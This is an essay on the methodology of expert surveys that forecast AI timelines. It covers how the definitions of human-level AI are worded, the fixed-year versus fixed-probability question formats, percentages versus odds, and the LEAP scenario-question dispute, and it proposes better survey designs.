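The survey changed the definition, the order of the questions and the assumption about disruption together, so their effects can't be separated. A new survey could vary each one independently, which would take eight versions. Half of the respondents would be asked about "tasks" and half about "occupations". Within each half, some would first name the hardest example they could think of, and some would be told to assume that science continues undisrupted. The 2023 survey collected 2,488 answers to the two questions. The same number would give about 311 per version, more than the 259 people who answered the HLMI question in 2016.

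If naming a hard example delays HLMI forecasts as much as FAOL forecasts, then the search for hard cases explains the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. If the gap remains in every version of the question, the wording itself affects the forecasts.

Testing some explanations requires extra survey questions. Researchers could separate feasibility from adoption by asking for both dates, one after the other. They could examine the role of physical work, trust and law by asking why respondents chose a particular job as the last to be automated, or by asking about desk jobs separately.

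One proposal is to ask some respondents about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Many would probably notice the contradiction and change one answer, and it would be useful to know which. A second proposal needs no new survey. In 2023, each respondent forecast four tasks from a list of 39, so some happened to get harder tasks than others. If those people also gave later dates for HLMI, the examples influenced what they took "every task" to mean.

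### Other definitions of human-level AI

Other surveys have used different targets, which vary in how much work the machines must do, how well and at what price:

| Survey | Work the machines must do | Standard | Cost limit | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | most human professions | at least as good as a typical human | none | 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | better than the median person paid to do the task | none | 2060 |
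| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | every task | better than human workers | cheaper than human workers | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | every occupation | better than human workers | cheaper than human workers | 2116 |
| LEAP, 2026 | at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | better than a professional at the 90th percentile | five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

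Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might put off some respondents or link the survey to a particular camp. They later wished they had said whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. Suppose a country has 500 occupations and the ten largest employ over half of its workers. Machines would need to master 251 occupations on the first reading and only ten on the second.

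The phrase "a typical human" is no clearer, and one expert wrote back that they couldn't tell what it meant. A typical human would perform surgery badly, so for that job Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, but they didn't specify this in their definition.

Grace and colleagues expected ESPAI's stricter definition to produce later dates, and at first it did. On the most similar version of the question, the 2016 median was 2057, compared with Müller and Bostrom's 2040. But the respondents were different people and more than three years had passed, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

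Zhang and colleagues then made the target easier again. They required only 90% of economically relevant tasks, dropped the condition about cost, and let many machines share the work "collectively". The forecast barely changed. The stricter definition gave 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method, and their easier one gave 2060. They also resurveyed people from the 2016 survey using the old wording. That group's forecast was later, 2076, as one would expect from a harder target, but the group included only 49 people, who were not randomly assigned to the old wording.

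Defining the event as something much easier to achieve may hardly change the forecast, while switching between "task" and "occupation" can change it by decades. Respondents seem to react more to the general idea of a question than to its exact conditions. Survey organisers still need a precise definition so that people can later judge whether the event has happened, but they can't assume that every respondent took in the details.

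The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in April and May 2026, using the most detailed definition in the table. The definition compares the system with a professional at the 90th percentile, who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. It uses 2025 levels of performance, so the target doesn't rise if people improve. The system must also be commercially available, which rules out one that exists only inside a laboratory. However, a footnote in the institute's summary describes the target as beating "top human performance", so a reader who quotes the footnote would be attaching the forecast to a harder event than the one in the full definition.

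### Conditions inside the question

A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else is true. ESPAI's HLMI forecast is conditional because it assumes that science continues undisrupted, and Müller and Bostrom used the same assumption. Suppose an expert gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but also thinks there is a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it. Their overall chance by 2047 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, so a headline of "50% by 2047" leaves out the risk of disruption.

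The assumption is also vague about what counts as a major negative disruption. A nuclear war clearly does, but a treaty that pauses AI research might be either a disruption or a sensible policy that respondents should include in their forecasts.

Sometimes a forecast becomes conditional only during the analysis. Müller and Bostrom left the answer "never" out of their averages, which therefore cover only respondents who gave a date. This matters most for the 90% threshold, because 16.5% of respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%, while only 4.1% said that it would never reach 50%. If the 28 people who answered "never" for 90% had counted as later than everyone else, the median would have fallen at about the 60th percentile of the remaining answers instead of the 50th. In 2023, ESPAI's organisers kept people who answered "never" in the forecast by entering their answer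 as 100 million years.

### What LEAP's 2050 date means

The LEAP question had two parts. Panel members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Panel members then said when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The institute's heading puts AGI "by 2050" without the condition, though the text below it includes it. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

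| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the curve is roughly straight between 2050 and 2065. 2057 is the fairer date to compare with an unconditional forecast. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

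These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and the middle expert on one question may not be the middle expert on the other. Here are three imaginary experts whose medians are also 80% and 50%:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 90% |
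| Median | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 10%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact result when the experts fall in the same order on both questions. For AGI, the two orders are probably similar, because people who feel sure it will happen also tend to expect it sooner. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median.

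The forecast is also about the panel's opinion. If AGI arrived in 2045 and the panel argued about it until 2048, the correct answer would be 2048. This possible delay is reasonable because the panel provides a clear way to decide the outcome, but a report should say that the date is when most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived.

### A checklist for defining an event

- Say how much work the machines must be able to do, and whether the percentage refers to tasks, occupations or workers.
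- Name the people to compare them with, such as the median person paid to do the job, and fix the year of the comparison.
- Set a cost limit, or say that cost doesn't matter.
- Say whether physical work counts, and what to do about jobs that require a human by law or custom.
- Decide whether one system must do everything or many systems can share the work.
- Choose between possible, on sale and in widespread use. If readers are likely to confuse them, ask about two of them separately.
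- Decide who will judge whether the event has happened, and on what evidence.
- For every condition, ask how likely the condition is, and publish that answer next to the conditional date.
- Let respondents answer "never", and keep those answers in the results.
- Give some respondents the main question first and others the examples first, to measure how much the examples matter.
- Before the survey goes out, ask a few people from the field to explain the definition in their own words and describe a machine that would only just fail it. If their machines are very different, rewrite the definition.

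## Choosing the form of the answer: dates, percentages or odds

A survey can name a year and ask how likely a technology is to arrive by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. AI researchers give later forecasts when the survey names the years, and in the 2023 ESPAI the difference for HLMI was 17 years. Asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages may matter even more when people think an event is very unlikely.

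### Two ways to ask about the same event

A fixed-years question names a year and asks how likely the event is by then. A fixed-probabilities question names a probability and asks when the event will become that likely. Suppose the event is a robot that can cook a meal in any kitchen. One imaginary expert might answer like this:

| Fixed-years question | Answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Answer |
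|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it within 10 years? | 15% | In how many years will it have a 10% chance? | 8 |
| Within 20 years? | 40% | A 50% chance? | 25 |
| Within 50 years? | 80% | A 90% chance? | 70 |

All six answers fit on one rising curve, and either half of the table alone would give much the same curve. If experts had a curve like this in mind and read their answers off it, the form of the question would hardly matter.

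Asking for a date differs from asking for a percentage when an expert sees a 20% chance that the robot never arrives. That expert can answer 80% for any distant year, but has to answer "never" when asked for the year the chance of arrival will reach 90%.

Respondents also make mistakes with both question forms. Grace and colleagues found that some respondents to fixed-probabilities questions wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. Across the two forms, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time.

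### How much later are fixed-years forecasts?

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave half of their respondents fixed-years questions and the other half fixed-probabilities questions. Each person kept the same form throughout, to avoid confusion. The fixed-years questions usually asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the fixed-probabilities questions about chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. (For HLMI, the last date was 40 years ahead. This began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

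The fixed-probabilities group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, compared with 34 years for the fixed-years group. The survey would therefore have reported 2040 if it had used only fixed probabilities, or 2057 if it had used only fixed years. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight.

The raw answers show the same pattern. In Adamczewski's tables, some of the fixed-years medians happen to be exactly 10% or 50%, so one can compare the groups without fitting any curves:

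| Event and chance | Median wait, fixed-probabilities group | Wait at which the fixed-years group's median chance is the same |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| FAOL, 10% | 40 years | 50 years |

For HLMI, the wait is twice as long in the fixed-years group at both points. For FAOL, the difference is smaller in proportion.

The effect also appears in forecasts of nearer milestones, such as when machines could replace retail salespeople. The median fixed-years respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier. The median fixed-years respondent gave it a 90% chance by 2073, while at least 85% of the other group put the 90% date well before then.

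Earlier surveys found an effect in the same direction. In the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found it on every prediction question. Their regression, which estimates the influence of one factor while holding others constant, implies that fixed-probabilities respondents gave HLMI timelines about 29% shorter, a result that was only just statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in 2019, with timelines 57% shorter. The 2023 figures of 17 and 34 years correspond to timelines 50% shorter. The essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* puts the gap at about 20 years in each ESPAI it covers.

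Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be the cause. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These workers answered similar questions during preparations for the 2016 survey.

These gaps are larger than some forecast changes that make the news. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The form of the question can't explain that shift, because ESPAI used both forms in both years. Grace and colleagues add that even the fixed-years group's 2023 forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years. But if a survey switched from fixed years to fixed probabilities between rounds, its forecast could move by more than 13 years even if no one's views had changed.

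### Why the two forms might give different answers

Nobody has established the cause, but the published answers count against some of the simpler explanations.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number a person has just seen. Someone with only a vague idea of the future may take 10, 20 and 50 years as the natural range and spread their percentages across it. This fits the forecasts for retail salespeople, where the middle date got a median of exactly 50%. But anchoring on those dates should make distant events seem closer as well as making near ones seem further away. The fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years away, beyond the last date on offer, so the fixed-years group should have given earlier forecasts for FAOL, but it gave later ones.

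People may also be reluctant to give very low or very high percentages. Someone who is nearly certain may write 90% because 99% sounds reckless. This would flatten the curve, making early dates look too likely and late dates not likely enough. AI Impacts observes that the fixed-years curves are a little flatter, and reluctance to go near 100% could explain why the retail sales forecasts took so long to reach 90%. But avoiding extremes can't explain the low end of the HLMI forecasts. If people avoided low percentages, the fixed-years group should have reached 10% sooner than the other group, but it took twice as long. Many respondents also gave extreme percentages. The median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, and more than a quarter of respondents gave retail sales a 100% chance by 2073.

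Respondents clearly rounded their answers, since nearly all the medians above are round numbers. Rounding can cause large errors when the answer is a date, because someone who is thinking of 35 years may write 30 or 50. But it would make fixed-years forecasts later than the other group's only if people tended to round percentages down or years down. Rounding also makes medians unstable. If a large share of respondents write either 20 or 50, a small change in opinion can leave the median where it was or move it by 30 years. An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret, because some people write it when they mean that they have no idea.

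The wording may also matter apart from the numbers. "In how many years?" assumes that the event will happen, while "how likely is it?" invites people to think of reasons why it might not. This would explain why fixed-years forecasts are later for both near and distant events. But the difference should then be largest for FAOL, the event that people doubt most, and at the 10% level the wait for FAOL grew by only a quarter while the wait for HLMI doubled.

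A survey could easily test some of this by asking half of the fixed-years respondents about 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half about 20, 50 and 100. Both halves would give forecasts for 20 and 50 years, so any difference between those forecasts would show how much the choice of dates matters. The survey could also ask another group for the probability that the event will *not* have happened, to see whether thinking about failure leads to later forecasts.

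### Which form is more accurate?

Nobody knows whether asking for dates or percentages gives more accurate forecasts of AI timelines. Grace and colleagues wrote after the 2016 survey that the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance, so they averaged the results from the two forms. They were no surer in 2023.

Researchers in the wider field use other names for the same choice. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues called the two methods "fixed probability" and "fixed variable values" in a 2008 comparison in *Decision Analysis*. Forecasting researchers also call them the quantile format, in which people give a value for each probability, and the probability format, in which they give a probability for each range of values.

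Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared the quantile and probability formats with 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on 31 May 2024. In the quantile format, participants gave five rates, which they thought the actual rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five ranges, from below 80 roubles to 95 or more. Everyone took a series of surveys, so the team could check whether people who forecast well in one also forecast well in another.

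The quantile format, which fixes the probabilities, did better on this test. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend quantiles for finding talented forecasters.

However, this result concerns reliability rather than accuracy, and forecasts can be reliable but consistently wrong. The team also had to score the two formats by different rules, so the scores don't show directly which set of forecasts was closer to the truth. The quantile format confused some people, who gave values that went down as the percentages went up. The result can help someone running a panel decide which members to trust, but it is weaker evidence about how a one-off survey should ask AI researchers for dates decades away.

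ESPAI could eventually test directly which form produces more accurate forecasts, because it assigned the forms at random and many of its milestones were only a few years away. The test would need some milestones to arrive later than respondents expected and others to arrive sooner. If AI reached every milestone sooner than both groups forecast, the fixed-probabilities group would look more accurate simply because its dates were earlier.

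### Percentages or "1 in X"

The most dramatic result on the form of an answer comes from a question about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament and published the results in the report introduced by *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The respondents were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, not the experts or superforecasters who took part in the tournament.

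When the graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When the institute asked for the answer in the form "1 in X", after showing examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first median is 750,000 times the second.

The second version changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. One reader of the announcement pointed out that people meet percentages in contexts like elections, where the chances are moderate, and long odds in contexts like lotteries. Another thought the rare examples mattered more, and suggested pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. A complete test would have four groups, combining each form of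 answer with and without the rare examples.

Tiny probabilities are awkward to enter in a percentage box. For example, 1 in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, which few people would think of typing. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present numbers to the public, says that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%. It also reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to convey a certain level of worry might therefore choose a lower probability when answering in odds, which matches the direction of the institute's result. But this difference in perceived risk is far too small to explain a factor of 750,000.

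An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts would probably be affected less than the public, because most of the tournament's experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on experts could be far smaller than on the public and still be enormous. If asking for odds and giving examples of rare events lowered AI researchers' answers by a factor of 100, the ESPAI median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster would become 1 in 2,000.

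### Grace's reply

Katja Grace responds to this objection in AI Impacts' FAQ. If a researcher's real estimate were 0.0001% and they felt obliged to enter a whole number, she argues, they would enter 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. If 5% stood for something tiny, the many answers of 10%, 50% or more would also need reinterpreting. She accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for numbers far below 1%, but the difference hardly affects the mean and doesn't affect the median.

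This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but a weaker defence of the 5%. The college graduates also had a median of 5% when they answered in percentages, and by Grace's reasoning that shouldn't have been a stand-in for a tiny number either. Yet their median fell to 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Perhaps they had no definite probability in mind to round, and built one from whatever the question supplied.

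Grace also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if the effect proved common, the lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. The experiment gives no reason to replace 5% with the graduates' second median of 1 in 15 million. That figure would make human extinction by 2100 fifty times less likely than being killed by lightning, and the lightning example may itself have lowered the answers.

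Her last argument is that people who think hard about AI risk will have come across other rare events. If such examples reliably lowered estimates, these people should give lower probabilities, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This is some evidence that AI researchers' answers are more stable than the graduates', but it isn't conclusive. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may think a lot about a risk because they are already worried about it.

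ESPAI's extinction figures therefore need a test that randomly assigns AI researchers to answer in percentages or odds, which nobody has yet run. Until then, it is reasonable to say that the median researcher answers 5% when asked for a percentage. It is much less safe to treat that 5% as a measured quantity and multiply it by the harm a catastrophe would cause.

This problem affects timeline questions less when the probabilities are moderate. A researcher who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years is unlikely to mean 1 in a million. The problem returns when the probabilities are low. The median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, which could mean impossible, 1 in 300 or 1 in 10 million. A survey that needs to distinguish these should ask for odds, and could show the matching percentage beside each answer to help people notice mistakes.

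### Randomise the form and publish each result

Nobody knows which form is best, so a large survey should use more than one and assign them to respondents at random. A difference between the forecasts would then reflect the form of the answer rather than differences between the people who used each form.

The survey should then publish each group's result next to the pooled one. For HLMI in 2023, one sentence is enough: "The combined forecast gives a 50% chance by 2047, with 2040 from respondents asked for dates and 2057 from those asked for probabilities." Readers can then compare the 2040 figure with the result of another survey that asked only for dates. With only the pooled figure, they can't tell how much of the difference between two surveys comes from the form of the questions.

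Pooling also makes experts look more divided than they are. If similar people answer the two forms differently, their combined answers have a wider spread than either group's alone. Adamczewski notes that a purist might therefore call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He still favours a pooled headline figure, because readers who have only separate results can pick the one that suits them. That is a good reason to publish a pooled figure, but the separate results can be published alongside it.

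As with tasks and occupations, a survey could also give a small random group of researchers both forms, some time apart, to see whether each person's timeline changes with the form.

If a small survey of, say, 50 people split its respondents between two forms, each form would get about 25 answers, too few to measure anything but a very large effect. The organisers might do better to choose one form, preferably the one used by the survey they most want to compare theirs with, and state it beside the result.

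Anyone who plans to repeat a fixed-years question should also consider naming calendar years. "Within 10 years" meant 2026 in the first ESPAI and 2033 in the third, so analysts have to fit curves before they can compare the rounds. If both had asked about 2040, analysts could compare the raw answers directly.

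## Asking experts to choose scenarios or predict one another

A survey can also describe several possible futures and ask experts which is most likely, or ask experts to predict what their colleagues will say. The first round of LEAP, in summer 2025, did both in one question, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as if it had asked a simpler one.

### Three questions that sound alike

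Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems can write a prize-worthy novel, outperform any freelance software engineer and finish years of research in months or even days. Murphy and colleagues asked the panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

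The institute's report, released in November 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most resembled the rapid scenario. The press repeated this, including Gizmodo, whose *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* said the experts gave tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". A footnote in the report described the question differently again, as asking for the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

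Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal, another writer there, explained it in detail. There are three different questions here:

| Question | Kind of answer | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | a probability | the report's main text, and Gizmodo |
| How likely is it that most panellists will say "rapid"? | a probability | the report's footnote, as titotal reads it |
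| What percentage of panellists will say "rapid"? | a share of people | the survey itself |

The last is a vote-share question, so its answer is a percentage but not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may put the candidate's chance of winning the election at 90%.

### A worked example

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid". If it doesn't, the expert still expects 20% to say so, because some people overestimate progress.

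The expected share is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances: 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The median share is 20%, because there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. Neither is 23%. (Titotal's own example imagines 57 panellists, and its rounded figures don't quite agree. If either 49 or 13 of them say "rapid", the expected number is 21 and the median is 13, not 20 and 11.)

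The expert's best answer depends on how the organisers score it. Murphy and colleagues score estimates of this kind by squared error, which punishes large misses heavily. Here is the average penalty for three possible answers:

| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36% | 868 | 24.7 |

Under squared error, the expert should answer 36%. If the organisers instead scored answers by the absolute difference from the result, the expert should answer 20%. The expert's actual probability of rapid progress, 23%, is not the best answer under either rule.

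It is also impossible to work backwards from the answer to the belief. These three imaginary experts would all answer 23%:

| Chance of rapid progress | Share saying "rapid" if it happens | Share saying "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The first expert trusts the panel completely. The second thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects a fifth of the panel to predict it. The third thinks it is fairly likely but expects half of the panel to reject it. The expected vote share equals the expert's own probability only for the first expert.

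When people expect some panellists to make mistakes in both directions, the vote shares they predict tend to exaggerate small probabilities. If 10% of panellists will misjudge the outcome, whatever it is, someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress should expect 28% of the panel to vote for it. An expected share of 23% would imply a chance of only about 16%.

### Which question did the panel answer?

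All this assumes that panellists answered the question as asked, which Titotal doubts. The full question runs to three and a half pages, mostly description of the scenarios, and doesn't repeat at the end what panellists should estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said afterwards that he had mixed up the questions.

The wording encouraged this. The instructions first asked panellists to predict, in percentages, how the panel would vote. They then asked panellists to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views", which conflicts with the first request because it asks for their own vote.

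The panellists' written reasons support the same conclusion. One argued for rapid progress by giving "a roughly ~35% chance of AGI" by the end of 2030, which is a forecast about AI itself. Another gave a reason to expect a split vote, predicting that opinion would stay divided whatever AI could do because systems would be brilliant at some tasks and poor at closely related ones. Nobody has counted how many panellists reasoned in each way, so the 23% is an average of answers to at least two questions in unknown proportions.

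### The institute's defence and correction

Within a month, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly but may still misdescribe some of the answers, since some panellists may have entered their own probability for the scenario instead of predicting how the panel would vote.

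According to titotal, Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, and his colleagues defended the choice of question first by saying that the institute wants to find out who forecasts well. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a plain probability, but anyone could score a prediction of the panel's votes by counting them. This is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not to leave out the plain question. In the same round, LEAP asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, and told panellists that it would never score the answers because the question was "inherently subjective". It offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead, and could have done the same for the plain question.

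The second argument is that experts know something about their peers. Karger imagines a panellist, Bob, who will say "rapid" no matter what happens. Researchers learn little from Bob's own view, but his prediction of everyone else's vote might be useful, and they can reward him for getting it right. Titotal replies that researchers can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel using one number. Someone who expects half the panel to say "rapid" may think progress has an even chance of being rapid, or may think the panel will answer at random.

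Karger also objected that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepts this. For example, the finding that experts expect slower progress than AI company leaders do also drew on forecasts of white-collar employment, which do not involve vote shares. But few of the survey's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and a reader who wants one number from a long report will probably take the one that seems to give the odds of transformative AI by 2030.

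*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a later survey, used the same scenarios. It describes its answers as each respondent's "subjective probability" of each scenario, and reports that the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. But its instructions told respondents to consider uncertainty about both what AI would be able to do in 2030 and how much experts would disagree about it. Anyone who followed them would have mixed a guess about other experts into the answer, so the 61.4% may not reflect only what economists believe about AI.

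### When the slowest option isn't slow

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios panellists had to choose from. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and can write songs as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panellists who expected less progress couldn't choose "less than this" or "none of these".

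Bouchard puts the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000, and points to forecasts that place capable household robots in the 2030s. This pessimism looks less justified now for software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The slow scenario requires only about 50%, though on longer tasks. Robots support Bouchard's case better. The objection doesn't depend on whether the slow scenario comes true, because respondents who expected less progress than that scenario had no way to say so.

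One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that "best match" covers such a person. A world with almost no progress is closest to the slow scenario, so it counts as slow, and a world beyond the rapid scenario counts as rapid. The author added that some panellists thought, contrary to Bouchard, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. More scenarios would also have meant more reading, and tired respondents give worse answers.

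The reply is logically correct, and it allows the three percentages to add up to 100%, but it also changes what they mean. If a panellist gives "slow" 28%, that figure includes worlds where robots can't load dishwashers, so it isn't the chance that they will. The institute's summary didn't keep to either meaning. It described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", although the scenario includes several things that AI couldn't do reliably in 2025.

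Psychologists also have good evidence that the list in front of people influences how they divide up probability, contrary to the reply's assumption.

### Partition dependence

Partition dependence means that the probability people give an event changes with how a question divides the possibilities into options. In a 2005 paper in *Management Science*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed that people start by giving every listed option an equal share and then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. Each answer therefore ends up too close to a third when there are three options, and too close to a fifth when there are five.

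Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance, but their answer falls 30% of the way from that belief to an equal split among the scenarios. With three scenarios, they report 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 17%. If the organisers add two more scenarios at the slow end, they report 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%, even though their belief hasn't changed.

Leaving an option out has a similar effect. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". When the researchers removed some of the main causes, people should have moved all of those causes' probability to "all other problems", but they moved far too little, and so did experienced garage mechanics. LEAP's panellists had a harder task, because their list had no such line and they had to remember that "slow" included everything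 slower.

Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

How much the tendency to split answers equally among the options affected the LEAP question is unknown, since every panellist saw the same three scenarios. The experts clearly didn't just split their answers equally, because they gave moderate progress almost half. Superforecasters expected 14% of the panel to say "rapid", experts 23% and the public 26%, so the people with the least expertise were closest to a third, which fits the theory. This was one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts. But the question about AI's effect on society, which offered six levels, doesn't show the same pattern. An equal split would put a third on the top two levels, and the experts gave them 32% and the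 public only 22%.

A future survey could measure the bias by giving half its respondents three scenarios and the other half five. The two extra scenarios might be "little change from today" and "well beyond the rapid scenario". If the list doesn't influence respondents, the percentages for "little change" and "slow" in the longer version should add up to about the percentage for "slow" in the shorter one.

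### When it helps to ask about peers

Asking experts to predict one another is worthwhile when an event has no agreed test. Whether progress is "rapid", for example, is a matter of judgement, so a later vote may be the only way to settle a forecast. It is then usually better to ask for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, as LEAP did in its later question on AGI, because the answer is the probability of a definite event. It still reflects doubts about the panel, but people are used to thinking about who will win a vote.

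The organisers also have to say who will vote. LEAP told panellists that the panel was 40% computer scientists and 10% economists. Across the first three rounds, the experts who responded were 22% computer scientists and 24% economists. The mismatch probably mattered little, because the groups gave similar forecasts, but it could shift the correct answer by several points on a question that divides the professions.

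Questions about peers can also bring out opinions that people would rather not admit. An employee of an AI company may hesitate to say that its products are dangerous but find it easier to say that 40% of colleagues think so. However, the employee may be wrong about what colleagues think.

Bayesian truth serum uses predictions about peers to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in *Science* in 2004. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what percentage of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose a panel votes on which scenario best describes the present:

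| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 30% | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Rapid | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |

"Moderate" is the most common answer, but "rapid" earns the most points because more people chose it than predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares, so it is positive only when the ratio is above 1 and negative when the ratio is below 1. People earn a second score for how accurately they predicted the shares.

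This scoring method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. Someone who privately believes that progress has been rapid will expect more "rapid" votes than someone who doesn't. They should therefore expect "rapid" to get more votes than the group as a whole predicts, so answering "rapid" gives them their best expected score. The proof requires a large group of people who share the same background assumptions and expect one another to be honest. In practice, most respondents would have to take the organisers' word that honest answers score best.

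Murphy and colleagues list Prelec's method among several of this kind, and the institute told panellists that it would use one of them for the 2030 vote. That could make the votes more sincere, but it can't make them correct, because a panel that is honestly mistaken about AI would still score well.

### A better set of questions

Titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability first and then for predictions about the panel. With a wider choice of scenarios and a factual question added, the set might look like this:

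| Question | What it measures | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario best matches AI today? | whether people disagree about the present | no score |
| How likely is each scenario to be the best match at the end of 2030, in your own judgement? Include "little change from today" and "well beyond rapid". | the expert's belief about AI | no score, or a prize for the best explanation |
| How likely is it that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid" at the end of 2030? | belief about AI combined with trust in the panel | against the vote |
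| If you yourself judge in 2030 that progress was rapid, what percentage of the panel will agree with you? | trust in the panel | against the vote, if the condition is met |
| How likely is it that a shop will sell a robot that can load a dishwasher in any home by the end of 2030? | belief about one definite capability | against the facts |

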